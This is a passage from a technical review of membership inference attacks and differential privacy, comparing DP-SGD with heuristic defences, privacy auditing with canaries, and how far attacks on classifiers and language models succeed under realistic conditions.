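A developer who chooses a heuristic defence has already given up a provable privacy guarantee. Aerni and colleagues argue that DP-SGD should therefore be compared with heuristic defences using noise low enough to match their accuracy. Their medium-accuracy version had an ε above 3,000 and their high-accuracy version an ε above $10^8$, both too large to guarantee any practically meaningful privacy.

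Even so, the high-accuracy version had a TPR of 9.5% on its most exposed canaries. SELENA and data-free distillation, the heuristic defences with similar accuracy, had TPRs at least 5.5 times as high. HAMP, which was about as accurate as the medium-accuracy version, leaked ten times as much. According to the paper, DP-SGD also took about as much computing as the least demanding of the other defences.

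A likely reason is that clipping and noise still act on every record when ε is enormous. A mislabelled image keeps producing a large gradient until the model fits it. Clipping limits the effect of that gradient at every step, while the gradients for patterns shared by thousands of images add up and outweigh the noise.

The accountant's ε also covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who sees every update, but the attackers in these tests saw only the finished model. Aerni and colleagues regard the gap between the privacy DP-SGD guarantees and how well it protects natural data as an open problem for theory.

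Lowy and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the dataset. That can explain only part of the gap here, because every reference model had trained on the same 49,500 ordinary images as the target, so the attacker was unsure only about the canaries.

There are also reasons not to rely on a huge ε. *Stolen Memories* (2019) tested differentially private models with an attack that uses the model's weights, and concluded that the practical benefits of a large ε "cannot be taken for granted". The table gives another reason, since raising DP-SGD's accuracy from 91.1% to 91.8% raised the canaries' TPR from 9.5% to 63.2%.

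That last row also weakens the main comparison, because SELENA and data-free distillation were slightly more accurate than the high-accuracy DP-SGD model that outperformed them. When DP-SGD matched data-free distillation's accuracy of 91.8%, its advantage was smaller, with a TPR of 63.2% against 72.2%. SELENA was even more accurate and had a lower TPR, although the design of its test limited that figure to around 50%. The evidence for DP-SGD is therefore strong only up to about 91% accuracy.

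The attacks on DP-SGD were also less specialised. Aerni and colleagues tried three kinds of canary and reported the worst result, but they used standard LiRA because they knew of no adapted attack that does better with only the finished model. If someone invents one, an ε in the thousands offers no protection against it. DP-SGD does have a practical advantage over the other defences, because a developer who needs a real guarantee can use the same software with more noise.

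### Why the last points of accuracy cost so much privacy

An argument in Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) may explain why every method leaked heavily near 92% accuracy. The paper is about long-tailed data, in which many different kinds of case are each rare.

Suppose there are 10,000 rare kinds of case, and each makes up one in 100,000 cases. Together they account for a tenth of the total. A training set of 100,000 records will contain exactly one example each of about 3,700 of these kinds, which together will make up 3.7% of future cases.

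A training algorithm can't distinguish a lone mistake from the only example of something real. If it ignores all lone odd records, the model has to guess on that 3.7%. Learning their labels improves the model's accuracy on the rare cases, but the model also learns the mistakes. Feldman proved that, on data of this kind, a classifier can't come close to the best possible accuracy without memorising some labels.

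By his definition, a model has memorised a record's label if it predicts that label but a model trained without the record probably wouldn't. This is almost a description of a membership inference attack. Suppose the model gives the label 90% of the time when trained with the record and 10% of the time when trained without it. An attacker who guesses that the record was in the training data whenever the model gives its label then has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%. Ignoring δ, differential privacy permits this only if $0.9 \le 0.1\,e^{\varepsilon}$, so ε must be at least ln 9 ≈ 2.2. An algorithm with a smaller ε can't memorise to that degree and must make more errors on the rare cases.

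The failure of DP-SGD near 92% fits this argument but doesn't prove that it applies. Aerni and colleagues could not find better settings, but somebody else might. They leave a formal statement of the limit as an open question. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) also says it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

The argument also doesn't justify everything that a model memorises. *SoK: Memorisation in Machine Learning* (2023) explains that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones look alike during training. The model probably memorises both, but only the useful ones improve its predictions on new cases. A hospital that corrects its records before training can therefore reduce memorisation without reducing accuracy. Collecting more examples of each rare condition should also help, because fewer patients would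 be the only example of their condition.

### From images to text

The three criticisms apply to any type of data. An average over 1,000 patients' notes can hide one exposed patient, just as an average over photographs can hide one exposed photograph. Most of the tests of SOFT and DuoLearn described earlier used such averages. TRAP's test with random four-digit numbers came closer to using canaries.

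The ranking of the defences is much less certain to carry over to language models. Aerni and colleagues left out public data, whereas developers usually fine-tune a language model that has already learned many rare words and facts. Such a model may need to memorise less of the private text to perform well, which could help DP-SGD and the heuristic defences to different degrees.

In the nearest comparison on text, SOFT, a heuristic defence, did better on AUC than DP-LoRA at ε = 100. But that test averaged over ordinary members, and nobody had tuned DP-LoRA to resist attacks at that perplexity. Testing both defences on canaries might rank them differently, as it did for data-free distillation.

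Feldman's theory needs the same caution because it concerns classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) describes itself as the first work to test the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of them. If that holds for text, a defence that suppresses memorisation could make the model worse at handling these combinations, and testing it only on the individual rare cases would miss this.

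Language models provide more direct evidence that adapted attacks matter. Against SOFT, attackers who wrote their own paraphrases found several times as many members at a 1% FPR. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) reports a similar result for the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens and that developers also build from training data. Removing selected tokens lowered a simple attack's AUC to 0.548, but an attack designed for the defence reached 0.694. Another defence had to delete roughly 115,000 rare tokens to lower the best adapted attack's AUC to about 0.591. At the vocabulary sizes that real models use, none of the defences reduced adapted attacks to random guessing.

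Label-only attacks have a counterpart in text. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pop Quiz Attack*, turn a text into multiple-choice questions and infer membership from the model's answers, so hiding token probabilities doesn't stop the attack. Its average AUC was 0.873 over six language models and four datasets. Instructions, filters and differential privacy all weakened it, but none removed the risk.

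Outside language models, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines attacks that reconstruct faces from image classifiers. Adapting the attacks to leading defences raised measured leakage by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59, and several recent defences with the best published results were among the worst affected.

SELENA's weakness could be worse in text. Hospital letters often follow a template, and clinicians paste passages from one note into another, so near-duplicates that differ in one important detail may be common. For a language model, the next token serves as the label, so two letters that are identical up to the name of a drug would resemble the two birds with different labels. Aerni and colleagues did not test such a case.

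Canary tests are also harder to run on small private datasets. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, 500 canaries made up 1% of the images and barely changed the models' accuracy. A clinic with 1,000 notes could plant only ten canaries at that rate. If each training run left out half of them, the clinic would need 3,200 fine-tuned models instead of 64 to collect the same 16,000 guesses about non-members. Planting 500 canaries would avoid the need for extra models, but a third of the training data would be artificial.

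## Auditing language models trained with differential privacy

Auditors can also use canaries to test a model trained with differential privacy and compare the result with the proven ε. They attack the training procedure and calculate how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it did. This gives a lower bound on ε, while the proof gives an upper bound.

### From attack rates to a lower bound

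Rearranging the two ceilings on the TPR gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \max\left\{\ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}},\;\; \ln\frac{1 - \delta - \text{FPR}}{1 - \text{TPR}}\right\}.$$

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 models with the note about the rituximab infusion and 1,000 without it, using DP-SGD with a proven ε of 4 at δ = $10^{-5}$. An attack flags 300 models in the first group and 50 in the second. The TPR is 30% and the FPR is 5%, so ε appears to be at least ln 6 ≈ 1.8.

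Some of that difference could be due to chance, so the auditor uses cautious estimates, a low one for the TPR and a high one for the FPR. At 97.5% confidence for each, the true TPR is at least 27.2% and the true FPR is at most 6.5%. With at least 95% confidence, the lower bound on ε is then ln(0.272/0.065) ≈ 1.4.

*SnapAudit* (2025), which audits private prompting, puts the same two estimates into the Gaussian curve instead:

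$$\mu \ge \Phi^{-1}(0.272) - \Phi^{-1}(0.065) \approx 0.9.$$

At δ = $10^{-5}$, a μ of 0.9 corresponds to an ε of about 3.9, almost the proven value. Both calculations use the same attack. The first makes no assumption about the algorithm, so a single pair of rates gives only a weak bound on ε. The second assumes that the whole trade-off curve is Gaussian, which is reasonable for DP-SGD with enough noise and many steps, but the resulting ε is reliable only if that assumption holds.

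Some published "empirical ε" values are not lower bounds in this sense. One of the two methods in *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a software framework for audits, calculates a confidence interval at each threshold and reports the highest upper limit. A cautious developer can sensibly use this value as a warning, but it doesn't show that the model leaks that much.

Suppose an audit finds that ε is at least 1, while the proof shows it is at most 4. The proof may be loose for this model, because it must hold even for the worst possible dataset and an attacker who sees every noisy update. Or the attack used in the audit may be weak, and a better one would find 3. The audit alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so a low result is poor evidence that a model is safer than its proven ε suggests.

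A lower bound above the proven ε is more informative, since it usually reveals a bug or a false assumption in the accounting, such as the shuffling problem described earlier. The auditor must first check that both figures use the same definition of neighbouring datasets. *Beyond Membership* (2025) describes canaries that give a lower bound above the ε for adding or removing a record when the audit swaps one record for another. This can happen without a bug, because a swap removes one record and adds another, which can double the ε.

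### Canaries for language models

Most developers cannot train 2,000 language models for one audit. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) used a method that needs only one training run. They made 1,000 canaries, put a random half of them into the training data and used the attack to guess membership for only 100 of the 1,000.

With δ = 0, differential privacy limits the chance that a guess is right to $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, so 100 guesses can do no better than 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads with that probability. If all 100 guesses are right, the auditor can rule out any probability that would produce this result less than 1% of the time. The probability must then be at least 0.955, since $0.955^{100} \approx 0.01$, which means ε is at least 3.05. Panda and colleagues allow for a δ of $10^{-5}$ and get 2.99, so even a perfect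 attack could not have confirmed the ε of 4 that they were testing.

Each canary was a prefix followed by a secret, usually a single token. Earlier auditors had picked the secret at random. Panda and colleagues tried rare tokens, rare pairs of tokens, tokens to which the model assigned low probability, and new tokens added to the vocabulary for the audit. A new token works well because nothing else in the training data changes the weights that represent it.

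They first tested the canaries on models trained without differential privacy, using only the loss as the score. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, at a 1% FPR, the attack identified 4.2% of the random canaries and 49.6% of those with new tokens. A developer who had planted only random canaries would have concluded that the model memorised very little.

They then fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model, with a proven ε of 4, on restaurant descriptions (E2E) and on conversations in which people describe themselves (PersonaChat). The table gives the lower bounds on ε at 95% confidence.

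| Canary's secret | E2E, LoRA | E2E, full | PersonaChat, LoRA | PersonaChat, full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New token | 1.24 | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Rare pair | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Rare token | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Unlikely for the model | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Random token | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Changing the canary raised the average lower bound on ε about tenfold, while the proven ε stayed the same. Weak canaries therefore caused much of the gap that an audit with random canaries would have found between the lower bound and the proven ε, and they may also cause some of the gap that remains. DP-LoRA and full fine-tuning with DP-SGD gave similar bounds overall.

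The conditions also made the audit easier. Training ran for 1,000 steps and sampled each canary about 100 times. When it ran for only ten steps and sampled each canary about once, the lower bound was zero, although the proven ε was still 4. The bound was also zero when the training loss covered the prefix as well as the secret. Replacing the random-token prefixes with real text lowered the bound on PersonaChat from 0.84 to 0.63. Most fine-tuning is closer to the conditions that gave low bounds, and a low bound doesn't show whether the model leaks less or is only harder to attack.

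Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, object that new tokens could never occur in a real user's text. They have a language model write canaries in the format of the private data, at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. The resulting emails are odd but mostly readable. Because they contain no private data, the auditor can inspect them and insert several copies without exposing anyone.

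These canaries gave stronger attacks on LoRA models than earlier designs did in tests on Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The temperature that made the canaries most revealing rose with the LoRA rank, so an auditor who changes the adapter may need new canaries. The main experiments did not use differential privacy, so they don't show how close an audit with such canaries would come to a proven ε.

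### Does resemblance to the pretraining data matter?

Marek and colleagues audited ordinary texts as well as canaries. They asked whether private fine-tuning leaks more when the new data resemble the model's pretraining data. For similar data, they used books, computer code and Enron emails from the Pile, the collection on which Pythia was pretrained. For different data, they used chat dialogues with summaries (SAMSum) and German Wikipedia articles.

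They fine-tuned Pythia 1B in four ways: training all the weights, training only the last layer (the "head"), LoRA, and prefix tuning, which trains artificial vectors placed before the text. The privacy unit was a chunk of 256 tokens. The main attack was RMIA with a shadow model, a reference model trained in the same way as the target but on other texts from the same dataset. The table gives average AUCs.

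| Method and reference | Similar, ε = 8 | Different, ε = 8 | Similar, ε = 0.1 | Different, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, shadow model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Head only, shadow model | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| LoRA, shadow model | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Prefix tuning, shadow model | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| All four, shadow model | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
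| All four, pretrained Pythia as reference | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Marek and colleagues conclude that data similar to the pretraining data leak more at the same ε, that LoRA generally protects best, and that practical protection requires an ε below 0.1. They also found that books already in the pretraining data leaked about as much as similar books that were not.

The results at ε = 0.1 undermine the main attack. Its AUC exceeded the proven ceiling of about 0.55 in 17 of the 24 combinations of method and dataset, including the full fine-tuning cases mentioned earlier, and reached 0.80 in the highest case.

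### Where the excess could come from

Sampling error can't explain an excess that large. Chance could raise an AUC from 0.55 to 0.80 only if the test were as small as about ten members and ten non-members. AUCs from a test that small would vary widely, but all 24 AUCs measured with the pretrained model as the reference fell between 0.50 and 0.52.

Marek and colleagues also report the best AUC from a search over the attack's settings, which raises every figure slightly. But they don't describe a different procedure for the pretrained reference, and its results stayed near 0.5.

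Members and non-members also did not differ much in difficulty to begin with. Min-K% Prob, which uses no reference model, would probably have detected such a difference, but it too stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

That leaves the shadow model as the most likely explanation. The paper says that the shadow model was trained on "a different split of the same fine-tuning data" but not where the non-members came from. If they came from the shadow model's own training set, the shadow model would predict them slightly too well. The target would then look better on members by comparison, even if it had learned nothing from them, because the attack would be detecting what the shadow model had memorised.

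This can be checked against the proof too. If the shadow model also had an ε of 0.1, exchanging a member with a non-member would change one record in each model's training set. The argument behind the earlier ceiling then gives

$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{e^{4\varepsilon}}{1+e^{4\varepsilon}} \approx 0.60.$$

Fifteen of the 24 results are higher still. So either the shadow model had weaker protection than the target, the split wasn't random, or something else went wrong. A non-random split could have a large effect because the experimenters cut long texts into chunks. If all the chunks of one book went to the same model, the attack could identify the book, and neither ceiling would apply.

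The private training itself may also be faulty. In a separate test, Marek and colleagues put prefixes of unusual tokens in front of 1% of the records and measured exposure. This score is 8 if the model ranks the planted prefix above all 256 alternatives and averages 1.44 if it has memorised nothing. With random tokens and full fine-tuning on the similar data, the average exposure was 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1. Many records shared the same few tokens, so a high score doesn't by itself show that a guarantee for single records was broken. But stricter privacy should not have raised the score, and this test used no shadow model.

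### What the benchmark still supports

The attack with the pretrained reference is more trustworthy. Without differential privacy, its average AUC was 0.97 on similar data and 0.88 on different data, so it can detect leakage when there is plenty. At ε = 8, these averages fell to 0.55 and 0.51. Private fine-tuning therefore stopped most of the leakage this attack detects, although training only the head on code still gave an AUC of 0.65.

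The results support a weaker form of the claim about similar data. Marek and colleagues repeated the experiment on six other models pretrained on the Pile. Similar data had the higher AUC at ε = 8 in six of the seven models, including Pythia 1B in the count, by 0.01 to 0.04. This is suggestive at best, because the experiment used only two "different" datasets.

The ranking of methods is harder to defend. With the pretrained reference at ε = 8, the average was 0.52 for LoRA and 0.55 for full fine-tuning on similar data, and the two were equal on different data. LoRA was faster, taking 5 to 16 minutes per run compared with 18 to 20 for full fine-tuning. The recommendation of an ε below 0.1 depends on the shadow-model attack, which needs to be repeated with non-members that neither model has seen.

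The quality of these models also limits what we can infer from the benchmark about useful ones. At ε = 8, fine-tuning clearly helped only on the chat dialogues, where perplexity fell from 15.6 to under 12. On code and emails, all four methods left the model slightly worse than the pretrained Pythia, so a developer would have no reason to release those versions, however little they leaked.

### The same ε with different leakage

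Developers can reach the same ε with many combinations of batch size, number of steps and learning rate. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice matters. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Enron emails and Llama-2 on TOFU, a set of invented author profiles, with ε from 1 to 16. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best model's improvement, to exclude any that seemed private only because they had learned nothing.

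They measured memorisation of secrets instead of membership. In one test on the emails, they searched for the shortest prompt that made the model produce a secret such as a phone number. For the profiles, they asked the model which genre an author writes in and counted the correct answers.

Models with the same ε differed greatly in how much they revealed. On a version of TOFU expanded fourfold by paraphrasing, some Llama-2 models with ε = 8 revealed more than 80% of the genres, while others revealed very little. The spread grew with ε, model size and dataset size, and was wider for full fine-tuning than for LoRA.

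All of this is consistent with the theorem, since ε is an upper bound and actual leakage can be lower. The bound for each fact was also higher than the per-record ε of 8. Each fact occurred in at least four records, so the group privacy bound gives an ε of at least 32 for the fact.

Hu and colleagues found in their regressions that larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorisation, and that the learning rate had the largest effect. Privacy accounting doesn't depend on the learning rate, because an attacker who sees every noisy update gains nothing when the updates are rescaled. But the learning rate does matter when an attacker sees only the finished model, because it helps determine how much of each update remains.

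These are also the settings that developers adjust to get a better model at a fixed ε. Hu and colleagues found that such tuning often increases leakage, so part of the improvement in quality comes from allowing leakage closer to the guarantee's limit. This complicates setting a standard, because a model with ε = 4 may leak more than one with ε = 8 that a regulator has tested and found acceptable. The test would have to cover a range of settings, or the standard would have to use an ε small enough for the proof alone to be sufficient.

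### Low attack success at a very large ε

*In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) tested DP-LoRA at values of ε that guarantee almost no privacy. The attack gives the model a hint, such as a partly masked copy of the answer, and measures how much the hint improves the model's prediction of the full answer. The improvement should be smaller for members, because the model has already learned them. The attack had an AUC of 0.942 against an undefended Llama model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuned on medical questions.

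For the private test they used a smaller Llama with 1 billion weights and ran nine other attacks as well.

| ε | AUC of plain loss | Highest AUC of any attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.508 | 0.524 |
| 50 | 0.508 | 0.531 |
| 100 | 0.512 | 0.537 |

Lu and colleagues credit the combination of LoRA and DP-SGD with protecting the data. But they don't report the quality of these models or the AUC of the same model trained without noise. Three epochs at a low learning rate may have taught the adapter very little, which would protect the data even without differential privacy. In the tests of SOFT, Zhang and colleagues' ensemble attack reached an AUC of 0.735 against DP-LoRA at ε = 100 on a Llama of the same size. The attacks and data also differed, but the two results fit Hu and colleagues' finding that ε alone is a poor guide to actual leakage.

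### What the attacker doesn't know

Even so, attacks often fail at values of ε where the theorem does not rule out success. Lowy and colleagues attribute this to the attacker knowing only the pool from which the records came, which may be part of the reason.

A sum shows how much this can matter. Suppose a hospital publishes the total of 1,000 patients' values, each +1 or −1, and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives an ε of about 8 at δ = $10^{-5}$. An attacker who knows the other 999 values can subtract them, leaving the target's value plus the noise. At a 1% FPR, the attacker can then detect the target up to 26% of the time.

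If the attacker knows only that the hospital drew the 1,000 patients at random from 2,000, half with each value, the total varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 22. This variation hides the target's contribution far better than the noise does. The attacker's TPR at a 1% FPR is then about 1.1%, barely better than guessing, even though the algorithm and its ε are the same.

Lowy and colleagues prove results of this kind for two basic private algorithms. One adds Gaussian noise to a statistic, and the other, the exponential mechanism, picks an option at random, favouring those with low loss. For certain pools, an exponential mechanism with ε = 7.5 protects against the less informed attacker as strongly as ε = 0.1 ordinarily would. The attacker's chance of guessing correctly is at most 52.5%, whereas the ordinary guarantee for ε = 7.5 would allow over 99.9%. They don't analyse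 DP-SGD or language models, so the factor of 75 can't be used to interpret an ε of 8 for a fine-tuned Llama.

The protection also depends on how much the attacker knows about the dataset. A colleague who helped assemble it may know nearly all of it, and a later leak of the other records could give a poorly informed attacker similar knowledge. A small ε would still protect the target in both cases.

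The protection also depends on the data. In Lowy and colleagues' simulations, the same ε gave weaker protection against the less informed attacker as the data became more spread out, because a wider spread makes easily identified outliers more likely. In the hospital's sum, the other patients' values conceal the target's because they all affect the same number. But if only one patient's note mentions rituximab, uncertainty about everyone else's notes may do little to hide what the model learned from that note.

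## How much attackers can infer under realistic conditions

Membership inference exploits overfitting, which developers already try to prevent because it makes models worse. Ordinary good training practice might therefore protect the training data well enough without any special defence. Liu, Oya and Kerschbaum made an early version of this argument in *Generalization Techniques Empirically Outperform Differential Privacy against Membership Inference* (2021). Using attacks that predate LiRA, they found that classifiers trained with ordinary techniques, such as starting from a pretrained model and stopping early, could be both more accurate and harder to attack than differentially private ones.

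Two papers from March 2026 make the same case using LiRA and other attacks, but they also cover only classifiers. The main evidence about language models comes from attacks on pretraining data.

### Attacks on pretraining data

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights. Members came from the training set of the Pile and non-members from its test set. No attack had an AUC above 0.6 on any kind of text except computer code, where AUCs reached about 0.7. On a sample of the whole Pile, attacks on the largest model had an AUC of 0.513 when they used the loss alone and 0.558 when they compared it with a reference model's loss.

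One likely reason is that Pythia was trained on each text only about once, as part of a very large dataset. In another family of models, trained for different numbers of epochs, the AUC rose steadily with each additional epoch.

Membership inference is also hard because members and non-members share a lot of wording. In the average non-member from biomedical papers, 41% of the seven-word sequences also occurred in the training data. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with an overlap of 20% or less, the AUC of the plain loss attack on these papers rose from 0.506 to 0.780 with the same model.

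This sensitivity helps explain why earlier studies reported much better results. Shi and colleagues, among others, used texts from before a model's cutoff date as members and later texts as non-members. When Duan and colleagues imitated this design with Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 and articles created from August 2023 onwards, the AUC of the reference attack rose from 0.579 to 0.796. They couldn't recreate the earlier experiments exactly, so they showed that date differences can produce AUCs this high, but not that these differences explain all of the earlier success.

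A benchmark can have the same problem even without a gap in dates. *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) includes a "blind" baseline, which ignores the model. On one version of the Pile's computer code, the baseline had an AUC of 0.79, almost as high as that of an attack using the plain loss (0.81). However, at a 1% FPR, the baseline identified no members and the loss attack identified 37% of them, so differences visible without the model explain the AUC better than they explain the confident identifications.

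Duan and colleagues found that when they replaced a single token of a training text with a random one, the attacks almost always classified the text as a non-member. The altered text still contains nearly all the original's information, so a failed attack on pretraining data is weak evidence that the model has retained none of a text's content.

### The strongest attack on pretrained models

The attacks of 2024 may have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the final version of the study introduced earlier. They pretrained their own models on web text for one epoch, with about 20 tokens per weight, and attacked each one using LiRA with 128 reference models.

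| Weights in the target model | AUC of LiRA |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

LiRA clearly beat random guessing, so the near-chance results on Pythia are probably due partly to weak attacks. But LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 under these conditions, and adding still more reference models hardly helped.

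Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million weights for two epochs on half its usual data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. For the model with 140 million weights, training for ten epochs raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. LiRA also identified more members when they enlarged the model and kept the dataset fixed.

The protection comes from training on each text only once and from having enough data for the size of the model. Fine-tuning usually meets neither condition, and attacks on fine-tuned models have been much more successful. The results may also not hold for models hundreds of times larger, for which nobody could afford to train 128 reference models.

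LiRA more easily detected texts that were longer or that appeared near the end of training. Its success on a text did not correlate with how easily the model could be made to reproduce that text, so a test for verbatim copying can't replace a test for membership.

### When the verdict depends on the training run

To see how reliable the attack was for individual texts, Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of the 302-million-weight model. The copies used the same roughly 500,000 texts and differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the batches. This dataset was about a thirtieth of the recommended size, so the attack worked better than it would after normal pretraining.

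The average AUC was 0.752 and hardly varied between copies, but the verdicts on many individual texts changed from copy to copy. For 18.4% of the members, the attack at a 2% FPR flagged the text in about half of the copies, so its verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Under a looser criterion, which counts texts flagged in roughly 28% to 72% of the copies, the share was 39.8%.

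Hayes and colleagues conclude that many correct guesses don't reflect reliable inference. That is a useful warning for a developer who wants to list the vulnerable texts after a single training run, but it is less reassuring for the people whose texts are in the data. Only 0.03% of non-members had verdicts that varied like coin flips across training seeds, because the attack rarely flagged non-members. Suppose the attack flags a text in half of the models trained with it and in 2% of those trained without it. A flag is then 25 times more likely if the text was a member, so the attacker learns a lot from it, even if the attack would have missed the text with another seed.

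### Base rates

How often a flag is right also depends on how common members are among the texts that the attacker tries. If this base rate is $p$, the share of flags that are right, called the precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

The table shows what an attack with a TPR of 4% at a 0.1% FPR would yield on a million candidates. These rates are close to LiRA's published result on a classifier of shopping records.

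| Share of candidates who are members | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20,000 | 500 | 98% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 900 | 82% |
| 1% | 400 | 990 | 29% |
| 0.1% | 40 | 999 | 4% |

The attack is the same in every row. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 40 here, and that isn't enough when the odds start at 999 to 1 against. To reach 95% precision at that base rate, an attacker with the same TPR would need an FPR of about two in a million. Most experiments use equal numbers of members and non-members, so an attack that looks nearly infallible in them may be useless for searching a large population.

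Differential privacy limits how much an attack can raise the odds that a record was in the training data. With ε = 2, δ ignored and a base rate of one in a thousand, no attack can have a precision above about 0.7%.

### Regularisation and transfer learning

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* applies this reasoning to classifiers of images and shopping records. The researchers trained some models with stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as dropout, weight decay and more varied alterations of the training images). For the image classifiers, they also used transfer learning, which starts from a model pretrained on a large public collection. The table shows the highest TPR among four versions of LiRA, each using 256 reference models.

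| Data | Training | Test accuracy | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Baseline | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularisation | 94.1% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 97.0% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Baseline | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularisation | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Traffic signs | Baseline | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Both | 98.9% | 0.2% |
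| Shopping records | Baseline | 94.9% | 4.5% |
| Shopping records | Regularisation | 93.2% | 0.8% |

The researchers conclude that these techniques can give strong empirical protection "at no accuracy cost", which is nearly right. Regularisation alone lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on the shopping records. The models with transfer learning were more accurate in every case, but they also used a different architecture and extra public data.

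How much the defence protects depends on how the attacker responds. On CIFAR-10, combining the two techniques made the standard version of LiRA 20 times less successful. But a version that assumes the same variance for every image worked better against the protected models, and an attacker who switched to it would be only 12 times less successful.

A real attacker also has to choose a threshold without knowing which examples the target was trained on. The researchers therefore set thresholds using only the reference models. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001%, but standard LiRA's FPR averaged 0.033% against the regularised CIFAR-10 models. At a base rate of 1%, its average precision was 67% against these models, compared with 95% against the baseline models. The version with a single variance was steadier, with a precision of 80%.

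None of these experiments used a language model, and we have good reason to doubt that the conclusion carries over. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model is a form of transfer learning, yet several attacks described earlier had AUCs above 0.9 against fine-tuned models. In the LoRA-Leak experiments, weight decay made no difference, and even extreme dropout left clear leakage.

The researchers also suggest an easy-to-compute warning sign, the ratio of test loss to training loss. Across 41 configurations, LiRA succeeded more often when this ratio was high, and models with a ratio below 2 were much less vulnerable. That threshold would mislead developers of language models. Even a good language model is uncertain about most next words, so its loss on members usually stays well above zero and the ratio stays close to 1. Chen and colleagues' window attack worked well even though fine-tuning had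 lowered the loss on members only slightly more than on non-members. The ratio also compares average losses, so it can't reveal a single exposed record.

### What counts as a threat

Three of the same researchers draw a broader conclusion. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, examine 13 attacks on classifiers and leave language models to future work. They set four conditions that an attack must meet at once:

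- The target isn't overfitted. Its training accuracy is at most ten percentage points above its test accuracy.
- The target is good enough to deploy, with a test accuracy within 5% of the best known result.
- The attack's precision is at least 95% at a base rate of 10%.
- The attack has a reasonable computing cost.

None of the 61 combinations of attack and dataset in the 13 papers meets all four conditions, and only 16 have the required precision. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that these attacks pose a weak threat in practice, that developers often sacrifice quality unnecessarily by using differential privacy, and that regulators could consider relaxing their requirements.

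Much of this count reflects how researchers ran their experiments. An attack's success against an overfitted model doesn't show whether it would succeed against a better one. For 24 of the 61 combinations, the papers didn't report enough to show whether the model was overfitted.

The condition on computation is also strict. Jebreel and colleagues rate an attack's computational demands as high if it needs two or more additional models, and they consider LiRA too demanding for most realistic scenarios. But in the LiRA re-examination, training 256 reference models for CIFAR-10 took about 29 hours. An attacker targeting a fine-tuned language model can often download a useful reference model for free.

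Jebreel and colleagues also argue, more generally, that unless a dataset covers a whole population, several people might match what the attacker knows, so the person concerned can plausibly deny being in it. If it does cover the whole population, they say, everyone's membership is already known. This argument is good when the attacker knows only someone's age and postcode, but much weaker when the attacker has a long clinical note that could describe only one patient. Jebreel and colleagues accept that membership alone can reveal a diagnosis if everyone in the dataset has the same disease.

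An attack with a precision below 95% can also do harm. An insurer might refuse cover to everyone flagged by an attack with 82% precision, which would harm both the members whose presence in the training data leaked and the 18% who were flagged by mistake.

### Unusual records, informed attackers and later attacks

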